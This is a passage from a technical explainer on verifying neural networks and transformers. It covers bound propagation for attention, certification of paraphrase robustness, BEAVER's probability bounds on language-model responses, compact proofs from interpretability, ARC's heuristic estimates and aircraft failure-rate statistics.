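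Outside verifiers can still do the computationally intensive search. TorchLean treats their results as certificates and checks them against its own definition of the network. This works well for bound propagation because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid linear lower bound for a ReLU. A checker can take the slopes that α-CROWN found and confirm the resulting bounds without repeating the optimisation.

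To benefit from this, a team has to write its network in TorchLean or import it, and the import can introduce errors. Users also have to trust the small core of Lean that checks proofs. When TorchLean runs a network on a graphics processor, it calls fast routines written outside Lean, which George and colleagues explicitly leave unverified. If such a routine adds numbers in a different order from the Lean definition, its output can differ from the one the theorem describes.

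## Transformers and language models

Bound propagation suits ReLU networks because every step except the ReLU is linear. Language models are *transformers*, which contain many more nonlinear steps. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its *attention* layers then mix information between tokens by multiplying numbers that all depend on the text.

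### Products of two uncertain numbers

An attention head, as Bollig defines it, has three trained matrices that turn each token's numbers into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token i, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result, usually scaled by a constant, is a score aᵢ.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the *softmax* function, pᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / Σ e^(aⱼ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
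3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

In a ReLU network, one factor in every product is a trained weight whose exact value is known. In steps 1 and 3, both factors depend on the text, and the verifier has only bounds for them.

If a single product qk has q = 2 + x and k = 2 − x, where x ranges over [−1, 1], then both factors lie in [1, 3], and interval arithmetic bounds the product between 1 and 9. The true product is 4 − x², which lies between 3 and 4.

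Linear bounds do better. Since q − 1 and k − 1 are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying out (q − 1)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives

qk ≥ q + k − 1 = 3.

In the same way, (3 − q)(k − 1) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ q + 3k − 3 = 5 − 2x, and swapping q and k gives qk ≤ 5 + 2x. Each upper bound reaches 7 at one end of the range, but their average is also a valid bound and equals 5 everywhere. The result is 3 ≤ qk ≤ 5. A verifier can search for the best mixture of the two bounds, much as α-CROWN searches for the best slopes.

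Splitting the range of x at zero closes the remaining gap. For x ≤ 0, q is at most 2 and k is at least 2, so (2 − q)(k − 2) ≥ 0, which gives qk ≤ 2q + 2k − 4 = 4. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x ≥ 0. The bound is exact here only because the maximum lies at the split. Fixing a ReLU's phase makes it linear, but a product stays curved on every piece, so proving a property that holds with little margin may require many pieces.

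The softmax adds two further difficulties. Suppose there are two tokens whose scores both lie in [0, 2]. Bounding the numerator and denominator of p₁ separately allows e²/2, or about 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing both by e^(a₁) avoids this:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(a₂ − a₁)).

This form gives a range from 0.12 to 0.88 for each weight, which is exact if the scores vary independently. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10 because the weights add up to 1, but separate bounds on the two weights allow anything from 2.4 to 17.6. A good verifier therefore has to keep track of the sum of the weights as well.

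Attention also spreads uncertainty quickly. In a convolutional network, a changed pixel at first affects only a small patch, but a single attention layer can spread a change in one token to all the others. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a verifier must bound a million attention scores per head, or about half that if tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

### From sentiment classifiers to small vision transformers

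Zhouxing Shi and colleagues derived linear bounds for attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They verified classifiers with up to three layers that judge whether a review is positive, letting the numbers representing one or two of its words vary within a small distance. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Gregory Bonaert and colleagues presented DeepT, which uses the rewritten softmax and the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. On average, DeepT proved robustness at radii 28 times as large as earlier methods could.

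VNN-COMP has a benchmark of *vision transformers*, which classify images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch as a token. Ladner and colleagues describe two such networks for CIFAR-10, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and uses 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

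The team also replaced *layer normalisation*, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the current values, which is one more uncertain number. After training, batch normalisation only scales and shifts by fixed numbers. The resulting networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 95% for ordinary residual networks.

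Even at this size, many proofs fail. Each of the 200 problems allows each pixel value to change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. ACT claimed to prove all 200, but those proofs are doubtful, and no other program proved more than 123. As in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team had left out the images that are easiest to verify.

Verifiers can handle larger transformers when few inputs vary. The benchmark with generated car views includes vision transformers. Its networks have at least 500,000 parameters, but only five input numbers vary.

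Language models are far larger than either. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested five openly available ones with 4 to 70 billion parameters, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many as the competition's CIFAR-10 transformers. Faster verifiers alone would not be enough to verify models like these, because it is also unclear what one should prove about a text.

### A box around paraphrases

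A small change to every pixel of an image leaves its content the same, but text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase may share no words with the original.

One way to define which changes to a sentence a proof should cover is to list acceptable replacements for each word. If each word of a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can cover them all at once by enclosing the numbers that represent each word and its synonyms in a box. But the proof depends on the list, and two words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be in another.

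The safeNLP benchmark works with whole sentences. It consists of two small classifiers, one for messages that ask a chatbot whether it is human and one for medical questions. The first has a legal motive, since European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers built the specifications:

1. They took a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise, and produced variants of it by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
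2. They used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to represent every variant as a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. The specification requires the classifier to put every point in the box in the right class.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

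It is less clear how these verdicts apply to sentences. In two dimensions, if two paraphrases lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is the unit square. The box includes the corner (0, 1), but there may be no sentence at that point, or the sentence there may mean something else. A third paraphrase at (1.1, 0.5) lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. The mismatch is much greater in 30 dimensions, where the box has 60 faces, and so is determined by at most 60 paraphrases, but has about a billion corners.

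A counterexample may therefore be a point that no sentence produces, so the 662 violations do not show that the classifiers misread even one message. Anyone can test the classifier directly on the paraphrases used to build the box, so a proof adds information only about other sentences that fall inside the box. The number of such sentences depends on Sentence-BERT, a much larger network that the proof does not cover. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, call this mismatch between regions of the space and meanings the *embedding gap*.

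One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. The specifications cover only failures to flag messages that should be flagged, so a classifier that flagged every message would satisfy all of them.

### Bounds on the response to one prompt

Another approach is to fix the prompt and prove something about the possible responses. Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

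BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability P that a model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check. At each step, it takes the most likely complete or partial response that it has not yet processed. It applies the check if the response is complete, and otherwise runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

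Suppose that a response can begin with token A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

- After A, the response ends with probability 0.9, so the response "A" has probability 0.54. It passes the check, so P is at least 0.54.
- After B, the response ends with probability 0.8, so the response "B" has probability 0.24. It fails the check, so P is at most 0.76.

Computing these bounds takes three runs of the model, one for the first token, one after A, and one after B. The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of everything still unexplored. The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops.

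This is branch and bound over responses instead of ReLU phases. BEAVER runs the model without relaxing it, so attention causes no difficulty, and a larger model only makes each run slower. Its order of exploration is also the best possible. To settle every response or beginning more likely than some tolerance, any such method must extend every unfinished beginning above that tolerance. Extending a beginning never makes it more likely, so BEAVER reaches all the beginnings above the tolerance before any others.

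Wadhwa and colleagues used three checks. One looks for any of 3,294 e-mail addresses from the leaked Enron archive, one applies fixed rules for insecure C and C++ code, and one uses the Detoxify classifier to detect toxic language. They call a prompt *risky* if P is below 0.9 and *safe* if P is at least 0.9. If the bounds lie on both sides of 0.9, the prompt stays *open*. The table gives the number of prompts in each group, out of 300 per check.

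| Model | Parameters | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

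Wadhwa and colleagues combined difficult requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave, so the high numbers of risky prompts do not describe ordinary use. A prompt labeled "safe" may still lead to a bad response one time in ten.

A stricter threshold would leave many more prompts undecided. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER's average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic response are 0.684 and 0.908, even though it had settled almost every complete or partial response with a probability above 0.001. The many less likely responses together make up more than a fifth of the total probability. To show that a model produces toxic output less than once in a million responses, BEAVER would have to explore nearly all of them.

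Their number grows with the length of the response, so the experiments stop at 16 tokens for e-mail addresses and 32 tokens (about two dozen English words) for the other checks. With these limits and at most 2,500 runs of the model per prompt, BEAVER took about two minutes for each code or toxicity prompt. It worked on 32 prompts in parallel and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model).

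Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a program that samples random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with less than a quarter of the runs. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. The sampling program is inefficient because a repeated response doesn't tighten its bounds.

This comparison provides little information about ordinary statistical testing. 2,500 runs are enough to sample 78 responses of 32 tokens. If half of them were toxic, the chance of such a result from a prompt with P of at least 0.9 would be below 10⁻¹⁷. For most risky prompts in the table, counting toxic responses would therefore give the same verdict with negligible doubt. BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds do not depend on chance, which matters most when P is close to the threshold. A related method by Nazeri and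 colleagues (2026) gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful responses, so it can prove that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

BEAVER's guarantee applies only to the exact weights and prompt, and only when tokens are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many chat services adjust these probabilities before sampling, and because they are computed in floating-point arithmetic, they may differ slightly on another machine. The guarantee also covers only whether a response passes the chosen check. Detoxify, for example, is itself a neural network, and a toxic response that it wrongly accepts counts as non-toxic.

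Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER on two models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. For each task, they sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts and bounded the probability of a bad answer given each chain. When the code drafted in the chain passed the security check, the final answer was still certified as risky for 22% of the chains in one model and 49% in the other. For toxicity, the models rarely departed from a decision to refuse (5.8% and 3.0%). Each result covers one prompt with one chain, so the percentages apply only to the sampled chains, but they show that a harmless chain of reasoning does not guarantee a harmless answer.

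### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts for each check at random from a larger collection, which pairs every request with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions. They can therefore use a standard calculation to turn the number of prompts BEAVER certifies as risky into a range for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection.

An e-mail prompt counts as risky if the model reveals a listed address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the e-mail prompts are risky for each of the five models. For toxicity, the lower limits range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for the worst model. Unresolved prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

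For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts as safe. By the same calculation, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 41% of the collection is safe in the same weak sense.

In these statements, the verdict on each of the 300 sampled prompts is certain, but the generalization to the whole collection is statistical. As with conformal methods, the result does not bound what an attacker can achieve by searching for the worst prompt. It also does not apply to kinds of instructions missing from the collection.

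Sampling may not have been necessary in this case. The toxicity collection has 50 requests with at most 200 instructions each, so it contains no more than 10,000 prompts. At the reported speed, BEAVER could process all of them in about 14 hours, and the statement about the collection would no longer involve chance. Sampling is unavoidable for the prompts that people might write, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

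### A limit that holds for every prompt

Adding a filter to a language model can provide a guarantee that holds for all prompts. In *Shh, Don't Say That!* (2025), Cornelius Emde and colleagues consider a language model that should answer only questions from one field. They train a second, smaller model on texts from that field. The smaller model gives each response y a probability G(y) without using the prompt.

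Let L(y | x) be the probability that the large model responds to prompt x with y. The filter lets y through only if

L(y | x) ≤ c · G(y),

where c is a factor that increases with the length of y. Otherwise the system draws a new response or refuses to answer. On a single attempt, a response that passes the filter appears with probability L(y | x), which is at most c · G(y), and a blocked response never appears. The limit c · G(y) therefore holds in both cases, and it does not depend on the prompt. If the system may draw up to T times, the limit is T times as high.

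For example, if y is an off-topic response of 20 tokens and the small model gives each token a probability of 1/1000, then G(y) = 10⁻⁶⁰. If c allows a factor of 10 per token, then c = 10²⁰, and no prompt can make the system return y on a single attempt with a probability above 10⁻⁴⁰.

However, the limit applies to each response separately, and there are as many possible responses of 20 tokens as there are prompts. Limiting the chance of any off-topic response would require knowing that the small model gives all of them together a probability far below 10⁻²⁰. The guarantee is thus most useful for a known list of forbidden responses. It also cannot exclude false or harmful advice that sounds typical of the field, because the small model may assign such text a fairly high probability. As in randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers the system with its added parts, and the language model on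 its own is as easy to manipulate as before.

### What no verifier can decide

Several theoretical results concern whether one program could, given enough time, determine whether any given transformer has any given property. The answers depend on how one idealises the transformer.

If the text has a fixed length and all values are exact real numbers, a transformer is a formula made of additions, multiplications, divisions, comparisons and exponentials. Alfred Tarski asked whether some procedure can decide all statements about real numbers that involve exponentials, and nobody knows the answer. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that such a procedure exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Bollig's lecture notes show that the same open question arises for simpler networks whose activation functions include the *sigmoid* 1/(1 + e^(−z)).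 The softmax for two tokens is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Completeness, which Reluplex achieves by fixing the phase of every ReLU, may therefore be impossible for networks with attention.

Some properties of transformers are undecidable if the input text may have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved that no program can determine, for every transformer of the kind theorists usually study, whether any input makes it answer "yes". In their proof, a text records every step of a computer's calculation, and a transformer uses attention to compare each step with the one before. The transformer can then answer "yes" exactly when the record is correct and ends with the computer stopping. Deciding whether such a text exists would mean solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved to be impossible.

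This construction needs attention that can pick out one position in a text of any length, which requires numbers of unlimited precision. Softmax with finite scores always leaves some weight on the other positions. Theorists often replace it with *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the highest score. When two scores tie for highest, as in 3, 7, 4 and 7, one version gives the weights 0, 1, 0, 0 and another gives 0, ½, 0, ½.

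Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that the problem becomes decidable when all numbers are limited to a fixed number of digits. It is still NEXPTIME-hard in some cases, so the time needed grows at least exponentially in the worst case. This result is stronger than NP-completeness because it rules out a fast general method without relying on any unproved assumption.

Later work found similar obstacles in other idealised models. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for a very simple kind of softmax transformer that has no information about token order. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that verifying transformers with hard attention is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

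The undecidability results do not apply directly to a language model in use, because it has a maximum text length and numbers of fixed precision. In principle one could try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length texts. The hardness results, like the NP-completeness of ReLU verification, do not rule out a short proof about a particular transformer.

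Bollig gives such a transformer, with two hard-attention layers, that checks whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. At each position, the first layer finds the largest number so far. If the number at that position is smaller, the network sets a flag to 1. The second layer finds the largest flag in the list, which is 0 exactly when the list is sorted. This argument proves the network correct for lists of any length, without bounds or case splits, but it depends on knowing what each part of the network computes.

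## A small transformer explained and proved: proofs of average accuracy

Bollig's proof about the sorting transformer is short because it uses an explanation of what each layer does. Training produces weights but no such explanation. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover one by working out which algorithm the weights carry out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used such an explanation to shorten proofs about a small trained transformer.

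### The largest of four numbers

The transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It has one attention head and no ReLU layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights, and on average the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The property to be proved is a lower bound on this percentage. Earlier specifications required a condition to hold for every allowed input, so one counterexample made them false. An average property has the form

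(inputs answered correctly) / (all inputs) ≥ b,

and a few wrong answers only lower b. The bound covers the whole input space, which is possible here because the correct answer is easy to define. However, it assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and it is no protection against someone who picks the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never returns more than the true accuracy, for any weights, and a record of that calculation for a particular network. The theorem is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

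The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) operations, which is feasible. But each additional number in the input multiplies the cases by 64, so an input of ten numbers would have about 10¹⁸ cases.

### What the network computes

The network has three parts. The attention circuit sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. The output circuit turns each number into scores for the possible answers, and the network averages these scores using the weights. A direct path then adds scores that depend only on the last number.

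In one network they examined closely, Gross and colleagues found that a number's attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each increase of 1 in the number, and hardly depends on its position or on the last number. After the softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by 1. For the input (12, 11, 7, 10), the weights are about 73%, 21%, 0.2% and 6%.

The output circuit mostly copies, giving the highest score to the same number it receives in almost every case. The direct path contributes little, so 12 gets the highest score overall. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so this barely affects average accuracy. The other 150 networks work the same way, and the same proof methods apply to all of them.

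### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The structure of attention makes most of the 16.8 million runs unnecessary. Take the input (12, 3, 7, 10) and a wrong answer such as 11. The network avoids this mistake if the score of 11 minus the score of 12 is negative. The softmax divides by a positive total, and multiplying by that total leaves a sum with one term for each number:

T(12) + T(3) + T(7) + T(10).

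If we ignore position, this sum is the average of two others:

T(12) + T(3) + T(3) + T(10) and T(12) + T(7) + T(7) + T(10).

If both are negative, so is their average. The same holds for every other wrong answer, so a network that is right on (12, 3, 3, 10) and (12, 7, 7, 10) is also right on (12, 3, 7, 10).

It is therefore enough to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, which gives about 87,000 combinations. Position has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order. The proof is called "cubic" because the number of operations it takes grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% and takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input.

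"Sub-cubic" proofs examine only pairs of numbers. Because numbers well below the largest were found to get very little attention, the proofs can assume the worst about their effect on the scores without loosening the bound too much. They also compute the worst contribution of each part separately. Like interval arithmetic, this ignores the dependence between the parts, which loosens the bound. When two parts depend on the same input number, Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the terms that depend only on that number from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

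The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving shared terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct path both reduced | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

For a network this small, the cubic proof offers the best trade-off. The sub-cubic proof takes a sixteenth of the operations, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 points lower. The proofs in the last two rows simplify more of the network but need no fewer operations, because every sub-cubic proof has to multiply out the matrices of the output circuit. Gross and colleagues understood that this circuit copies numbers but not how its matrices do so, and they found no way to bound it with fewer operations.

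The bounds also show how well an explanation fits. The more closely a network's attention scores followed the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention", the higher the bound that a given type of proof tended to give.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

The attention scores are the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix before multiplying, the proof had to allow for the discarded parts to combine in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the accuracy bound useless, even though the main pattern in the scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one and ignoring the rest looks harmless.

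For example, suppose that a score contains 1,000 unexplained terms, each 0.01 or −0.01, with no pattern in the signs. Their total is typically about 0.3, because most of them cancel. A proof that uses only their size must allow for a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 2 before these terms are added, the network is almost always correct, but the proof fails. Adding up the actual terms would give the exact total, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work. If the result passes through two more sums of this kind, the overestimate grows from about 30-fold to about 30,000-fold.

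In one variant, which simplified the direct path and bounded the remainder crudely, the proved accuracy was 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues suspect that the way such errors cancel in a real network often has no short explanation. If so, understanding a deep network's algorithm would not be enough to write a short proof about it.

### A ReLU layer that adds around a circle

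*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a network with a ReLU layer. The network adds numbers modulo a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Other researchers had explained the rest of a transformer trained for this task but treated its ReLU layer as a black box.

The new explanation is that the layer performs numerical integration, which means approximating the area under a curve by a sum. In simplified form, each neuron has its own angle φ and computes ReLU(cos(s − φ)), where s is proportional to the sum of the two inputs. The next layer multiplies this by cos(2φ) and adds up the results. With many evenly spaced angles, the total is close to a multiple of the integral over a full circle,

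∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s).

The result depends only on the sum of the inputs and repeats each time that sum completes a full cycle. The paper backs its account with a formal proof. A proof of this kind can bound the gap between the sum and the integral without running the network on every pair of inputs.

### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

People had to explain the network before they could write these proofs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) automates part of that work by searching for a *circuit*, a subset of a network's neurons or filters that gives nearly the same outputs as the full network when the rest are fixed at constant values such as zero.

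Researchers usually compare a circuit with the full network on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ for every input within ε of the given images. They connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the outputs. The setup resembles the one for verifying monotonicity, which puts two copies of a network side by side.

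Fixing the other parts at zero is somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be zero in the real network. A further guarantee therefore covers any values they reach for inputs in the region. On the given images, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's for all these values.

The basic search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, making each removal permanent if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. This can leave unnecessary components. For example, if three components contribute a, b and −b to a sum, removing only b or only −b changes the sum, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search leaves no unnecessary components if adding components never breaks a valid circuit. Requiring both guarantees at once ensures this property under certain conditions on the regions.

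They also compute a lower limit on circuit size. For example, if every valid circuit must contain neuron 3 or 7, and also neuron 8 or 9, then no valid circuit has fewer than two neurons. In some runs the search found a valid circuit of exactly the minimum size, which shows that no smaller one was possible.

The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits for which α,β-CROWN proved the first guarantee. Components are neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the rest.

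| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Road signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, but only because the search rejects any that don't. It is more informative that the circuits found by the usual sampling methods often fail, even though a few more components would have been enough to make them hold. For the guarantee about the other parts, between 33% and 63% of these sampled circuits held.

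Proving a circuit shows that a few filters reproduce the network's output near certain images, but a person still has to work out what those filters do to explain the network's behaviour there. The proof also doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification, since α,β-CROWN has to analyse the whole network together with the circuit. The method therefore works only for networks that verifiers can already handle.

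### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that one could deal with unexplained errors by assuming typical behaviour instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing this alternative. A *heuristic argument* estimates a quantity from a network's structure without proving anything about it. Its basic rule is the *presumption of independence*, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described in 2022. Under this rule, quantities are treated as unrelated until someone finds a reason why they are related. For the 1,000 unexplained terms, the rule gives a typical total of 0.3 instead of the worst-case 10.

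The rule is most useful for rare events. In an example adapted from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If nothing in the network connects them, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. If the second condition then turns out to hold whenever the first does, the estimated probability of a catastrophe rises to 10⁻¹².

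ARC does not expect people to understand these arguments, because an algorithm will use them. The explanation of a network could be as large as the network and as hard to read. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no larger than about the size of the network, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must deduce the estimate from the network's structure, not just extrapolate from test runs.

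### Random networks without a single run

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for ordinary layered networks with random weights. It estimates a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

For example, we can calculate exactly, without sampling, the average output of the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the earlier sections when x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal numbers. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of such a number averages √2/√(2π), or about 0.56, so y averages about 1.13.

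In deeper layers, the arguments are only approximately normal. Wu and colleagues therefore pass a list of *cumulants* from layer to layer. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The list must be finite, so the method treats the omitted cumulants as zero or negligible.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best method matches the average accuracy of sampling while using fewer operations, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. Measured in arithmetic operations, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The present programs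 often take longer to run than sampling.

They also estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold. Using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network, they kept the typical error below 30%, even for events expected only about once in 100 times that many runs. For events this rare, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero.

### Trained networks

Training makes some of the omitted cumulants important, so this method does not carry over to trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes recording during training which cumulants to track, but nobody has yet shown that this works. In earlier experiments on small language models, structure-based methods did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws more inputs from regions where the rare event is likely and corrects for this. Jacob Hilton of ARC discusses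 this work in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

The problem is unsolved even for random networks. In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest because its methods break down as networks get deeper. The current round uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. ARC expects the best methods to avoid sampling altogether, but one contestant's own report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes a mixture of 75% propagation and 25% sampling that did better than either alone. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

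### When an estimate is wrong

A correct proof can be too weak to be useful, like the one that guarantees an accuracy of 0.0003%, but the property it states is true. A heuristic estimate can be wrong without any sign of the mistake in the calculation. If the three one-in-a-million conditions always occur together for a reason that nobody has noticed, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Sampling can also give a wrong answer, but the samples provide a margin of error.

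The theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds the average error over random weights, not the error for any one network, so it does not remove this objection. Someone could choose weights for which the omitted cumulants matter most. One can check an estimate for common events by running the network, but the rare events that motivate the method would require impractically many runs.

ARC also does not require the algorithm to check the explanation it receives. ARC argues that a method for building explanations during training would come with its own guarantee of accuracy, averaged over the randomness of training. That guarantee would be a reasonable basis for trust, but none exists yet for networks trained in the ordinary way.

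The case for estimates is strongest for events as rare as one in a billion, because sampling almost never encounters them and worst-case bounds on a large network are usually too loose to rule them out. ARC mainly wants to use its estimates in training, to make a dangerous event less likely even if it never occurs in the training data. A rough estimate could help there if changes that lower it usually lower the real probability too. Using the same estimate as evidence that a finished system is safe would require much more confidence that the analysis has not missed a connection.

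## Aircraft certification: how proofs and tests are combined

Before an aviation authority approves a system, it wants to know how rarely the system fails. For a neural network, most of the evidence comes from running the network many times. A short calculation gives how many runs are needed to support each claimed failure rate.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a random input with an unknown probability p, and n independent tests produce no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives

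n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were any larger, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, so p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one of the n tests fails, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence.

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, hours of operation are counted instead of tests. Under guidance for large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. Regulators based this limit on a rough calculation from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about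 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them.

To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, a system would have to run for 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years. If 1,000 computers each simulated flights 1,000 times faster than real time, they would finish in about four months. But the result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has enough real flights to check that.

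Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini express the same limit differently in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for a thousand more, which is far too low for a passenger aircraft.

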